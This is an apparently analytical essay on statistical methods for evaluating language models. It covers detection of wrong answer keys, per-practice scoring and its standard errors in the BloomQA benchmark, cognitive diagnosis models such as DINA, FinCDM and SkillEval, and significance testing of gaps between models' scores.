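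Someone with the right expertise has to read each flagged item, because a plausible distractor can produce the same pattern of answers as a wrong key. The method flagged six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond, whose makers had two other experts check every item. Land and Bikel suggest that weak models guessed on these six items while strong ones agreed on a plausible distractor.

Wrong keys are also useful for detecting leaks. On the items with suspect keys, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate responses, agreed with the key 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmarks' labels during training, or its makers may have tuned it to do well on those benchmarks. Either way, its high score on them is poor evidence of good judgement.

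The method also worked with fewer models, though less well. Of the top 100 items, 97% were true errors with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, ranking the items by how many models missed them did slightly better, at 75%. BloomQA's panel of eight models could therefore have produced a useful list of items for experts to read. The list would probably be less accurate than these figures suggest, because the 100 most suspicious of 19,164 items are more extreme than the 100 most suspicious of 2,400.

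### Deciding what to do with an item

An item that every model gets right doesn't help rank them. The evaluator should first check whether a clue gives the answer away, as in SM_06, or whether the item has leaked. If the item is sound, whether to keep it depends on the purpose of the test. Most of the items that Land and Bikel removed for unanimous answers were ones all the models got right, and many of these were about safety. A test that has to confirm a minimum standard should keep such items, because the evaluator would want to know if a future model failed one. A test meant only to compare strong models can drop them to save money.

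When every model gets an item wrong, the answer key is the first thing to check. Land and Bikel read the 27 items that all the ordinary language models missed and judged that 22 had a wrong key and five had no single best answer, so none was simply too hard. Most of these items asked which of two or more responses was better, and a test of difficult facts would probably contain more items that models miss because the material is hard. If a specialist confirms the key, the item is worth keeping to test stronger models.

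Test conditions can also make an item too hard. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had zero discrimination. Most of the data came from models that had to choose an option without writing any working. Many of these items might separate models well if the models could do the calculation first, so an evaluator should try that before discarding them.

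A person should also read any item with negative discrimination, preferably looking at the options before the key. If the key is wrong, the evaluator should correct it and mark every model again. If two options are defensible, a new distractor may fix the item, but the models then have to answer it again. If the item is sound, it should stay even though the best models miss it, because with a panel of eight, the negative value may come from a single model's mistake.

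Deleting such items automatically would bias the test toward the models that already lead. Their scores would rise because their errors on those items would no longer count, and the remaining items would agree more closely with the original ranking. The test's statistics would improve even if the leading models shared a real misconception. The evaluator should therefore set the removal rules before looking at the scores, and publish the results with and without the removed items.

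## Scoring each practice

A dietitian who wants to know whether a model gives sound advice on alcohol needs a score for that one practice. The simplest score is the share of the practice's questions that the model answers correctly. It is based on far fewer questions than the total score, so chance affects it much more.

BloomQA's diet test has 2,400 questions on 55 practices, or about 44 per practice. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions:

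SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of independent questions. The panel averaged 61% in diet. With 44 questions, the standard error at that accuracy is 0.07, so a measured score of 61% is compatible with a true score from about 47% to 75%.

But the 44 questions come from only 11 scenarios, each asked at four Bloom levels. If a model always got all four versions right or all four wrong, the effective *n* would be 11 and the standard error would be 0.15, which widens the range to 32–90%. The actual standard error lies between this and the value for 44 independent questions. If answers to the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 3ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.12. The other fields are similar, with 67 questions from 17 scenarios per practice in teaching and 46 from 12 in caregiving.

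With so many practices, some scores will be unusually high or low by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy were 61% on all 55 dietary practices. Even with the smaller standard error, its lowest score would typically be near 44% and its highest near 78%. A reader could easily mistake these for a real weakness and a real strength.

### BloomQA's mixed model

To use the data more efficiently, Chen and colleagues fit one regression to all the answers in a field:

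logit(*p*) = β₀ + β(model) + β(level) + *u*(practice)

The terms work as follows, with figures from diet:

- β₀ is the starting point, DeepSeek-V3 answering an Analyze question on a typical practice. Its value of 0.372 logits corresponds to a 59% chance of success.
- β(model) is the difference between another model and DeepSeek-V3. For Kimi-K2 it is +0.355.
- β(level) is the difference between another Bloom level and Analyze. For Remember it is +0.392.
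- *u*(practice) is how much easier or harder a practice is than the typical one.

For Kimi-K2 on a Remember question about a typical practice, the sum is 1.119 logits, which means a 75% chance of answering correctly. The chance falls to 53% if the practice is one logit harder and rises to 89% if it is one logit easier.

The regression estimates the β terms directly but treats the practice terms as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This combination makes it a mixed model, and it pulls thinly tested practices toward the average. Roughly, a practice keeps this share of its measured distance from the average:

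σ² / (σ² + *s*²)

The variance *s*² is the part due to chance, about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)) in squared logits. If σ is 1 and accuracy is 61%, a practice with four answers keeps about half of its distance, and one with 44 answers keeps 91%. The practice with fewer answers should be pulled more, because an extreme result from four answers is probably mostly luck. In BloomQA the pull is negligible, because all eight models contribute to each practice's estimate. Diet, for example, has about 350 answers and keeps 99% of its distance.

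Practices differ a great deal in difficulty. Chen and colleagues report standard deviations of difficulty (σ) from 0.78 to 1.58 logits across the three fields. Judging by the standard errors of the intercepts, σ is smallest for teaching and largest for caregiving. If a model has a 50% chance of success on a typical practice, its chance on a practice one standard deviation harder or easier is 31% or 69% at the smallest σ, and 17% or 83% at the largest.

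In diet and caregiving, the best and worst models differ by only about 0.6 logits, so a question's practice matters more than which of the eight models answers it. Some of the variation between practices comes from faulty questions, such as those about men who neglect their prenatal vitamins, and the regression can't distinguish a hard practice from one with badly written questions.

The formula also has no term for a model that is unusually good or bad at one practice. The differences in difficulty between practices, in logits, are therefore the same for every model, so all eight profiles have the same shape and differ only in height. This limits the gap between the best and worst diet models to about 16 percentage points on any practice. Chen and colleagues report a median gap (the model spread) of 51 points, which must come from a different formula.

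An evaluator could add a term for each combination of model and practice, and another for each scenario. The first would estimate how much the profiles really differ, and the second would stop the regression from counting four versions of one story as four independent pieces of evidence. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for such layered regressions. The paper recommends the software for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and gives 20–30 per group as a rule of thumb for conventional tests.

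### Models that depart from the pattern

Although the regression assumes that all profiles have the same shape, its errors can show where they don't. For each pair of a model and a practice, called a cell, Chen and colleagues compare the number of correct answers with the number the regression predicts. They divide the difference by its standard deviation:

*z* = (observed − expected) / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

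They flag a cell if *z* is above 3 or below −3, with a correction for the large number of cells. For example, if the regression predicts 61% on a dietary practice with 44 questions, the expected count is about 27 correct answers. *z* passes one of these limits if the model gets 17 or fewer right (below 39%) or 37 or more right (above 84%).

| Field | Cells | Better than expected | Worse than expected | Share flagged |
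|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 288 | 7 | 31 | 13.2% |
| Diet | 440 | 8 | 5 | 3.0% |
| Caregiving | 416 | 14 | 6 | 4.8% |

If a cell fits, the model's overall level and the practice's difficulty already predict the score. In diet, 97% of the cells fit, so a table of Kimi-K2's 55 scores would mostly repeat that Kimi-K2 is a little better than the other models and that some practices are hard for all the models.

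However, fitting the regression is weak evidence that a model has no particular strengths. If a model's true accuracy on a dietary practice were 41% instead of the predicted 61%, the check would miss the difference more than half the time.

The check can also raise false alarms because it treats the four versions of a scenario as independent. If they were completely dependent, the true standard deviation would be twice as large, and chance alone would push about 13% of cells past the limit. Even a correlation of 0.3 among a model's answers to the same scenario would be enough to produce the 13 flags in diet.

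Many of the flags in teaching probably come from Mixtral 8×7B, which Chen and colleagues single out for the largest swings. For a typical teaching practice, the regression predicts that Mixtral will get 32% right at Analyze and 10% at Apply, but it scored about 20% at both. These scores suggest that Mixtral was guessing or always giving the same letter. If so, it would do worse than predicted on easy practices and better on hard ones, and its flags wouldn't be evidence of what it knows about teaching.

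### Questions that need more than one skill

In BloomQA, each question tests one practice, so an evaluator can score a practice by counting correct answers. Counting works less well when a question requires several knowledge points, because a wrong answer doesn't show which one was missing. Examiners handle this with a Q-matrix, a table that lists the knowledge points each question requires. Here is one for three invented accounting questions.

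| Item | Leases | Deferred tax |
|---|---|---|
| Value a rented warehouse | 1 | 0 |
| Record a tax bill that falls due in a later year | 0 | 1 |
| Find the deferred tax on a rented warehouse | 1 | 1 |

A cognitive diagnosis model combines the Q-matrix with the answers to infer which points an examinee has mastered. A simple and widely used one is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a model either has or hasn't mastered each point and needs all the required points to answer properly. Two parameters allow for exceptions. The slip, *s*, is the chance that a model with all the required points still answers wrongly. The guess, *g*, is the chance that a model lacking at least one of them answers correctly. So

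*P*(correct) = 1 − *s* if the model has mastered every required point, and *g* otherwise

Suppose three items test a single point, each with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, and the model has a 50% chance of having mastered the point before the test. A model that has mastered it answers each item correctly 90% of the time, and one that hasn't does so 20% of the time. Each right answer therefore multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

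- Three right: 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 91, a 99% probability of mastery
- Two right: 4.5 × 4.5 × 0.125 ≈ 2.5, or 72%
- One right: 4.5 × 0.125 × 0.125 ≈ 0.07, or 7%

A single answer can change the evaluator's conclusion from near certainty to serious doubt. The starting probability also matters. If the model is strong overall and the evaluator starts from an 80% chance of mastery, two right answers out of three give a 91% chance instead of 72%.

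Only some items work like an "and" gate. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle about people trading books. Models with both required skills solved it 74% of the time, and models with only one solved it 22% or 33% of the time. But for another item, which involved a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu, models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time, so DINA's assumption that the Urdu skill is necessary would be wrong there.

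The verdicts also depend on who fills in the Q-matrix, and experts often disagree. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to link the 26 items of a physics test to common misconceptions about heat. The experts' Q-matrix had 76 links. GPT-5's most confident answers included 41 of these and 52 that the experts had left out.

They then used each table to predict the answers of about 614 students, and measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The experts' table reached 0.717 and GPT-5's best table reached 0.780. This suggests that expert labels are a poor gold standard for this work, though, as the researchers point out, a better fit doesn't prove that GPT-5 understood the misconceptions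 better.

### FinCDM: three questions per concept

In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied cognitive diagnosis to finance with a framework called FinCDM. They took 70 concepts, such as leases and fixed assets, from the outline of China's exam for certified accountants. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor each wrote one question per concept, and the team gave the resulting 210 questions to 30 models.

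FinCDM searches for a set of hidden skills that can reproduce both the table of answers and the Q-matrix, rather than using DINA's formula directly. It then combines the two results into a mastery value for each model and concept. Kuang and colleagues count a concept as mastered if this value exceeds 0.9. They call the value a probability, although the final formula can produce any number from zero upward.

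The counts of mastered concepts sometimes disagree sharply with accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts mastered, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k | 84% | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 39 |
| GLM-4 | 63% | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 20 |

GLM-4 ranks first by concepts mastered but gets about 78 of the 210 questions wrong. If mastery meant answering all three questions correctly, and each question tested one concept, all 78 errors would have to fall among the 90 questions on the other 30 concepts. That is unlikely, so the mastery counts probably reflect the method as much as the models' knowledge. The model that gets 84% right is still the better choice for an accounting assistant.

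Three questions are too few to judge whether a model has mastered one concept. With the slip of 0.1 from the DINA example, a model that has mastered all 70 concepts would get at least one question wrong on about 19 of them. If the starting odds of mastery are even, none of those 19 would reach a 90% probability of mastery.

Kuang and colleagues checked their method on two concepts it had identified as missing from Claude 3.5, which had answered all six questions on them incorrectly. Five auditing experts labelled the questions without seeing the original labels, and four chose exactly the same concepts. This is good evidence for the labels but not for the diagnosis, which anyone could have reached by counting the wrong answers.

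The team's most useful finding is that 101 accounting questions from FinEval, an older benchmark, cover only 38 of the 70 concepts. Commercial law alone came up 13 times. A total score on those questions is weak evidence of how well a model knows the 32 missing concepts. An evaluator can find these gaps from the Q-matrix without testing any models.

### Skills found by language models

Specialists can't easily label a benchmark of thousands of questions, so Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini name the skills each question requires. It produced 13,276 different skill names for 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reasoning, graduate-level science and following instructions. A program grouped names with similar meanings into 100 skills. The team then estimated how well 3,811 models had mastered these skills, using a neural network in place of DINA's formula.

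Three engineers with master's degrees judged 780 pairs of a skill and a question, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. The engineers judged only whether a listed skill was necessary, so they could not find skills missing from the labels. Some of the groups are also very broad. "Truthfulness of Nested Statements" has 1,880 questions, including one about who caused an event in a story.

When Arda and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, the estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 with the earlier ones. For a rival method without named skills, the correlation was about zero, and at best 0.43 after the researchers rotated its results to match. This stability is an advantage, because a profile that changed with every training run would be useless. However, the questions, answers and Q-matrix stayed the same each time, so a wrong Q-matrix could give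 equally stable results.

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) used the models' answers to correct the Q-matrix. They started with hard competition-style mathematics problems, then removed problems that fewer than 5% of models solved and models that solved fewer than 5% of the problems, which left 903 problems and 2,765 models. A program converted the text of each problem and its solution into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then sorted the problems into 28 groups of at least ten. Each group became a skill in a draft Q-matrix.

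The estimation method, based on DINA, starts with 90% confidence in each entry of the draft and changes an entry if the models' answers contradict it strongly enough. One problem involves two quadratic equations that share a root. The draft listed it under complex numbers because they appear in the solution. The revised table instead lists equation solving and the range of functions, which are closer to what a solver has to do.

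"Mastery" has a weak meaning in this study. Models credited with all the skills for a problem still solved it only about half the time, and models not credited with all of them solved it 15% of the time. If the earlier three-item example used a slip of 0.5 and a guess of 0.15, one right answer out of three would still give a 54% probability of mastery.

### What a profile adds to the total score

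The average of a model's 28 mastery values has a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their estimates, and it would be worrying if the two disagreed. But the average therefore adds almost no information beyond accuracy. The value of a profile has to come from the differences between skills, and the best test of those differences is whether they predict answers that weren't used to estimate them.

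Kuang and colleagues report that FinCDM predicted 93.8% of answers correctly, but they had used the same answers to fit it. They also don't compare its predictions with predictions from the total score, so it is unknown how much FinCDM improves on them, if at all.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) diagnosed 41 models on 35 mathematical abilities and used the profiles to predict which unseen questions each model would answer correctly. They report AUCs of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark, against 0.50 for the total score. The comparison is unfair because they calculated the AUC separately for each model. A model's total score predicts the same chance of success on every question, so it can't rank the questions and its AUC must be 0.50. The profile could do better just by reflecting that some abilities, perhaps geometry, are hard for every model. A fair baseline would combine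 the model's total score with the average difficulty of each ability.

SkillEval offers a better comparison. Arda and colleagues predicted the results of 200 models that were new to the network. They first used the same average profile for every model, which gave an average AUC of 0.682. Giving each model its own profile, based on its answers to 7,618 other questions, raised the AUC to 0.693. Nearly all the success in predicting which questions a model would get right therefore came from knowing which questions were hard, rather than from knowing the model.

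They also measured how well a model's mastery of a skill predicted its accuracy on new questions about that skill, after removing the effect of its overall accuracy. The correlation was 0.35, but it was still 0.22 when they shuffled the skill labels among the new questions within each benchmark. When they removed the effect of the model's accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks, the correlation with the real labels fell to 0.02. The skills therefore gave some information beyond overall accuracy, but almost none beyond the subtask scores, which evaluators can calculate without a diagnosis model.

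Choosing a model separately for each question gave a larger gain. Arda and colleagues used the profiles to pick one of 3,811 models for each of 1,905 new questions, and got 65.7% right, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model. About 44 of the 78 additional correct answers came from mathematics, where the strongest model overall was rather weak. A different model, chosen by a single ability score and used for every question, got 53.0% in mathematics, nearly as much as the 54.2% from using the skill profiles. So picking the best model for each benchmark would probably have produced much of the gain.

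The next table compares the number of questions behind each score.

| Test | Knowledge points | Questions per point | Measured gain over a total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloomQA, diet | 55 | 44, from 11 scenarios | No test of prediction, but 97% of cells fit without a profile |
| FinCDM | 70 | 3 | Unknown |
| SkillEval | 100 | 139 on average, but fewer than 10 for 36% of skills | Correlation of 0.35 after removing overall accuracy, against 0.22 with shuffled labels |
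| Liu and colleagues | 28 | About 32 in the draft | Unknown |

SkillEval's average number of questions per skill is misleading because the questions are spread very unevenly, with hundreds on each of a few skills. FinCDM spreads its questions perfectly evenly but has too few on each skill. BloomQA's design is best suited to scoring single practices, though it has fewer independent questions than it seems to.

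### When to report a profile

Someone choosing a model for general use in one field seldom needs a score for each practice. Scores by field are worth reporting because the differences between fields are large. When Chen and colleagues put the three fields into one regression, letting each model's strengths vary by field improved the fit far more than chance would. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, averaged 36% in teaching and 75% in caregiving.

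A profile of scores for each practice is useful when a decision concerns particular practices, for example if a clinic wants a model to answer questions only about diet in pregnancy. It can also help find faulty questions. Before publishing a profile, an evaluator should check that it improves predictions of a model's scores. To do this, the evaluator splits the test into two halves, keeping all questions about the same scenario together. The evaluator predicts each model's scores in the second half from its total score and the difficulty of each practice, then predicts them again, adding the model's strengths and weaknesses from the first half. If the new predictions are no better, the profile is mostly noise and the total is enough.

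The number of questions depends on the size of the difference that matters. The table assumes an accuracy of about 61% and independent questions.

| Questions per practice | Standard error | What the score can support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | Reading the questions if the model misses all of them |
| 10 | 15 points | A rough warning |
| 25 | 10 points | Choosing which practices to examine more closely |
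| 100 | 5 points | Detecting a 20-point gap between two models about four times in five |
| 400 | 2.4 points | Detecting a 10-point gap equally often |

Research on models also suggests that scores based on few questions are unreliable. In *Beyond Scores*, the abilities whose estimates agreed poorly with plain accuracy consistently had fewer than ten questions. In SkillEval, a model's profile based on 500 randomly chosen answers, or about seven per skill, had an average correlation of only 0.57 with the profile based on all its answers.

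A long profile can contain errors even when the data are good. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 items covering 30 skills, with each skill appearing in about 50 items and the slip and guess rates both set to 0.3. Their method got 98% of the verdicts on individual skills right, but it got all 30 right for only about 61% of the simulated models. Doubling the number of items raised the 61% figure to 94%.

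Chen and colleagues recommend at least 30 practices, six models and about 1,000 questions per model, or about 33 questions per practice. With four versions of each story, each practice would have only about eight scenarios. The full set of questions is enough to estimate how much practices vary in difficulty, but eight scenarios are too few to judge one model on one practice.

BloomQA could score each practice much more precisely if the diet test used 2,400 different scenarios at one Bloom level each, instead of 600 scenarios at all four. Each practice would then have 44 independent scenarios with the same number of replies. The full set of about 5,000 scenarios would provide about 90 per practice, close to the 100 in the table. This design would lose the direct comparison between levels, so a test meant to score practices and compare levels would still need some scenarios at all four.

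If more questions aren't available, the evaluator can combine related practices, such as all the ones on pregnancy, and report one score for the group. The evaluator should report each score with its range of uncertainty. A range such as "between 45% and 75% on alcohol" shows a dietitian that the model still needs checking, even if it is less satisfying to read than "has mastered alcohol".

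## Judging whether the test separates models

A clinic choosing between two models needs to know whether the gap between their scores is larger than luck would produce. Chen and colleagues compare models by their total scores in each field and by the model spread on each practice, the gap between the best and worst models' chances of success. The totals separate some of the models. The spreads are harder to interpret because the regression printed in the paper can't produce spreads as large as those reported.

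### What the totals separate

| Model | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.2% | 58.6% | 74.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 63.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-80B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% |

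No model leads in all three fields. All eight models score within 12 points of each other in diet and within 9 in caregiving. In teaching, Llama and Mixtral score far below the other six.

GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the larger GPT-4o in every field. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the scenarios, which may have made them easier for it to interpret. An evaluator could check this by having another company's model write half of the scenarios.

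A gap between two models' scores is statistically significant if equally good models would rarely differ that much by luck, usually less than 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues' regression compares each of the other models only with DeepSeek-V3, so it tests seven of the 28 possible pairs. It shows no significant difference between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, Kimi-K2 or GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues nonetheless name DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Kimi-K2 as the strongest models in teaching and describe all three results as highly significant.

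Testing all 28 pairs would fill the gap but make it more likely that some pair appears to differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. Testing each of the six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

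With 28 pairs, the correction requires a gap of 3.12 standard errors instead of 1.96. If all 2,400 questions are independent, a diet score near 61% has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 1.4 points. Two models must therefore differ by about 4.4 points in diet, and by about 4 points in the other fields.

Two features of the test change these figures. Each scenario has four versions, and if a model's answers to them always agreed, the standard error would double. But all the models answer the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores in a pair, and its effect partly cancels out of the difference. If two models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls by 29%. In Mandujano Reyes's data on six small models, it fell by about a fifth.

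The next table shows how many of the 28 pairs pass the corrected limit under three assumptions.

| Field | Four versions always agree | All questions independent | Independent, and models correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| Diet | 2 | 14 | 19 |
| Caregiving | 1 | 8 | 15 |

All 13 safe pairs in teaching include Llama or Mixtral. If the questions are independent, the test also separates five pairs among the top six models: DeepSeek-V3 from Qwen3-80B and GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B from the same two, and Kimi-K2 from GPT-4o. The only safe results in diet are Kimi-K2's leads over Llama and Mixtral, and the only one in caregiving is GPT-4o-mini's lead over Mixtral.

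Anyone with the response matrix could replace these three columns with one. For each of the 600 scenarios, take the share of the four versions that model A answered correctly and subtract model B's share. The standard error of the difference between the two models is then

SE = *s* / √600

where *s* is the standard deviation of the 600 differences. This allows for both the shared questions and the repeated scenarios.

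To separate models, a test needs large gaps between their scores as well as many questions. Mandujano Reyes compared six models that scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three fell just short of significance under a second, equally defensible method. *evalci* (2026) compares nine models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant. By contrast, *APEX-Accounting* (2026) separates 34 of 36 pairs with at most 160 tasks, and both exceptions are pairs of neighbours.

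### Two cutoffs for the model spread

For single practices, Chen and colleagues report large model spreads in all three fields.

| Field | Practices | Median model spread | Practices with strong separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 36 | 0.714 | 35 (97.2%) |
| Diet | 55 | 0.509 | 33 (60.0%) |
| Caregiving | 52 | 0.433 | 30 (57.7%) |

A median of 0.509 means that on half of the dietary practices, the best model's estimated chance of success is at least 50.9 percentage points above the worst model's. A gap that large would matter a great deal to a dietitian if it were real.

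The paper's cutoff for a meaningful spread is 0.5 in the methods section but 0.20 in the results section, which describes anything above 0.5 as unusually strong. The table's last column can't be based on the 0.5 cutoff. The median spread in caregiving is 0.433, so at most half of the caregiving practices can have a spread above 0.5, but the table counts 57.7% of them.

A cutoff of 0.20 is possible but unlikely, because it would leave oddly few practices between the cutoff and the median in caregiving and diet. In caregiving, 22 practices would fall below 0.20, only about four between 0.20 and the median, and about 26 above the median. In diet, 22 would fall below 0.20 and only five between 0.20 and the median of 0.509. A cutoff of about 0.4 would fit all three fields better, though the paper doesn't mention one.

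Chen and colleagues justify the 0.5 cutoff by comparing it with school grades, where a student with 100 marks out of 100 is clearly better than one with 50, and most American students' grades fall between 80 and 100. But grades usually summarise a whole course, while a practice in the diet test has only 44 questions about 11 scenarios, so a gap that would be decisive between two course grades could be due to chance on a single practice. The cutoff should depend on how much scores vary by chance and on how large a difference would affect the user's decision.

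### The largest spread the regression allows

The printed regression has no term for a model's strength on a particular practice, so the best and worst models are *g* logits apart on every practice. The gap in probability still depends on the practice's difficulty.

Suppose the best model's logit on a practice is *x* + *g*/2 and the worst model's is *x* − *g*/2. The spread is

σ(*x* + *g*/2) − σ(*x* − *g*/2)

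where σ converts a logit to a probability. It is largest when *x* = 0, so that the two models are equally far above and below 50%. The expression then simplifies to

largest spread = σ(*g*/2) − σ(−*g*/2) = tanh(*g*/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on scientific calculators. In diet, Kimi-K2's coefficient is +0.355 and Mixtral's is −0.297, so *g* is 0.652. The most favourable practice would give Kimi-K2 a 58% chance and Mixtral a 42% chance, a spread of 0.16.

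| Field | Gap *g* in logits | Largest possible spread | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 2.760 | 0.60 | 0.714 |
| Diet | 0.652 | 0.16 | 0.509 |
| Caregiving | 0.600 | 0.15 | 0.433 |

All three medians exceed the limit, and so does the spread of 0.912 for SM_06, the practice about students' predictions. Averaging over Bloom levels can't explain this, because an average of four gaps can't exceed the largest of them. Chen and colleagues might have compared the best model at its easiest level with the worst model at its hardest. That would raise the limits to 0.78 in teaching, 0.27 in diet and 0.37 in caregiving, which is still too low to explain the medians in diet and caregiving.

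The spreads must therefore come from a calculation that Chen and colleagues do not describe, though they call the results "adjusted". They may have fitted a second regression that lets each model have its own strengths, or used each model's raw accuracy on each practice. Spreads based on raw accuracy would include a lot of chance variation.

The teaching result depends on the two weak models, Mixtral and Llama. The largest spread the regression allows in teaching falls from 0.60 to 0.44 without Mixtral, and to 0.09 without both.

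### The spread that chance produces

Even if all the models are equally good, chance differences in their scores produce a spread above zero. Statisticians have worked out how large this spread should be in small samples, which factories use to monitor their measurements. SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants* gives an expected range of 2.847 standard deviations for eight values from a normal distribution. The range varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation 0.82 times that of the individual values.

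For scores on a practice, the relevant standard deviation is the standard error of one model's score. For the diet practice, this is 0.07 if all 44 questions are independent, and 0.15 if only the 11 scenarios are. Eight equally good models would have an average spread of about 0.21 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

| Field | Chance spread, independent questions | Chance spread, independent scenarios | Reported median |
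|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.714 |
| Diet | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.509 |
| Caregiving | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.433 |

Chance alone would therefore put a typical dietary practice above the 0.20 cutoff, even with independent questions. Eight copies of the same model would show "meaningful separation" by that cutoff if their errors were independent.

Differences in the models' overall accuracy raise the expected spread slightly, to between 0.24 and 0.43 for diet and between 0.20 and 0.38 for caregiving. The reported medians are higher, but not by much if models tend to get all four versions of a scenario right or all four wrong.

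Giving every model the same questions reduces the spread expected by chance, because an unusually hard scenario lowers every model's score and leaves the gaps between them mostly unchanged. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the chance spreads in diet would fall from 0.21 and 0.42 to 0.15 and 0.30. Chance spreads would also be smaller on very easy and very hard practices, where scores have less room to vary. The observed spreads in diet and caregiving could therefore reflect real strengths and weaknesses, but the published figures are not enough to establish this.

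Chen and colleagues could settle the matter with a simulation:

1. Fit a regression with terms for the model, the Bloom level, the practice and the scenario, but no term for a model's strength on a particular practice.
2. Use the estimates to generate an invented right or wrong answer for every model and every question.
3. Calculate each practice's spread from the invented answers, with exactly the same formula as for the real ones.
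4. Repeat this 1,000 times and record the median spread each time.

If the real median of 0.509 were larger than nearly all of the 1,000 simulated medians, models would differ on particular practices in ways their total scores don't predict. If it fell in the middle, overall ability and luck would be enough to explain it. This check would be more sensitive than looking for single scores that depart from the regression, because it would add up many small departures.

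*PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by the performance of the code they write, uses a test that needs no simulated answers. It shuffles which model produced which solution to a problem and compares the spread of the models' ratings before and after. For BloomQA, an evaluator could randomly reassign the eight sets of four answers to each scenario among the models. This preserves the differences in difficulty between scenarios and keeps the answers to the four versions together. However, it erases the differences in overall accuracy, so it tests only whether the models differ at all. In teaching, the evaluator would have to leave out Llama and Mixtral, because with them included the models would obviously differ.

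### These questions or similar questions

Whether two models differ also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the test, of which the actual ones are a sample.

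In BloomQA's teaching test, Kimi-K2 got about a dozen more questions right than GPT-4o-mini. At temperature 0, a second run would give nearly the same answers, so Kimi-K2 is probably slightly better on these 2,400 questions. But the gap is half a percentage point, less than half of its standard error, so GPT-4o-mini could easily score higher on a new set of scenarios.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error treats the questions as a random sample, so it is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The team tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite.

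A clinic needs generalized accuracy, because its clients will not be the people in the test scenarios. For BloomQA, the larger set of questions is easy to define, since it consists of all the scenarios the program could write about the same practices. Real clients' questions may be quite different, and no standard error accounts for that difference.

Keller and colleagues also estimated accuracy with mixed models, the type of regression that BloomQA uses. On GPQA-Diamond, these gave the narrowest ranges for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Mixed models can also divide the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Average accuracy was about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Language models answered each question more consistently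 on the table task, but its questions differed more from one another. Adding questions would therefore do more to make scores precise on the table task, while repeated runs would help more on the logic task.

The same analysis estimated how difficult each question was for the 22 models. GPQA-Diamond's question writers had labelled each question's difficulty, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the median difficulty for models was nearly the same for each label. NIST suggests that models and people may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

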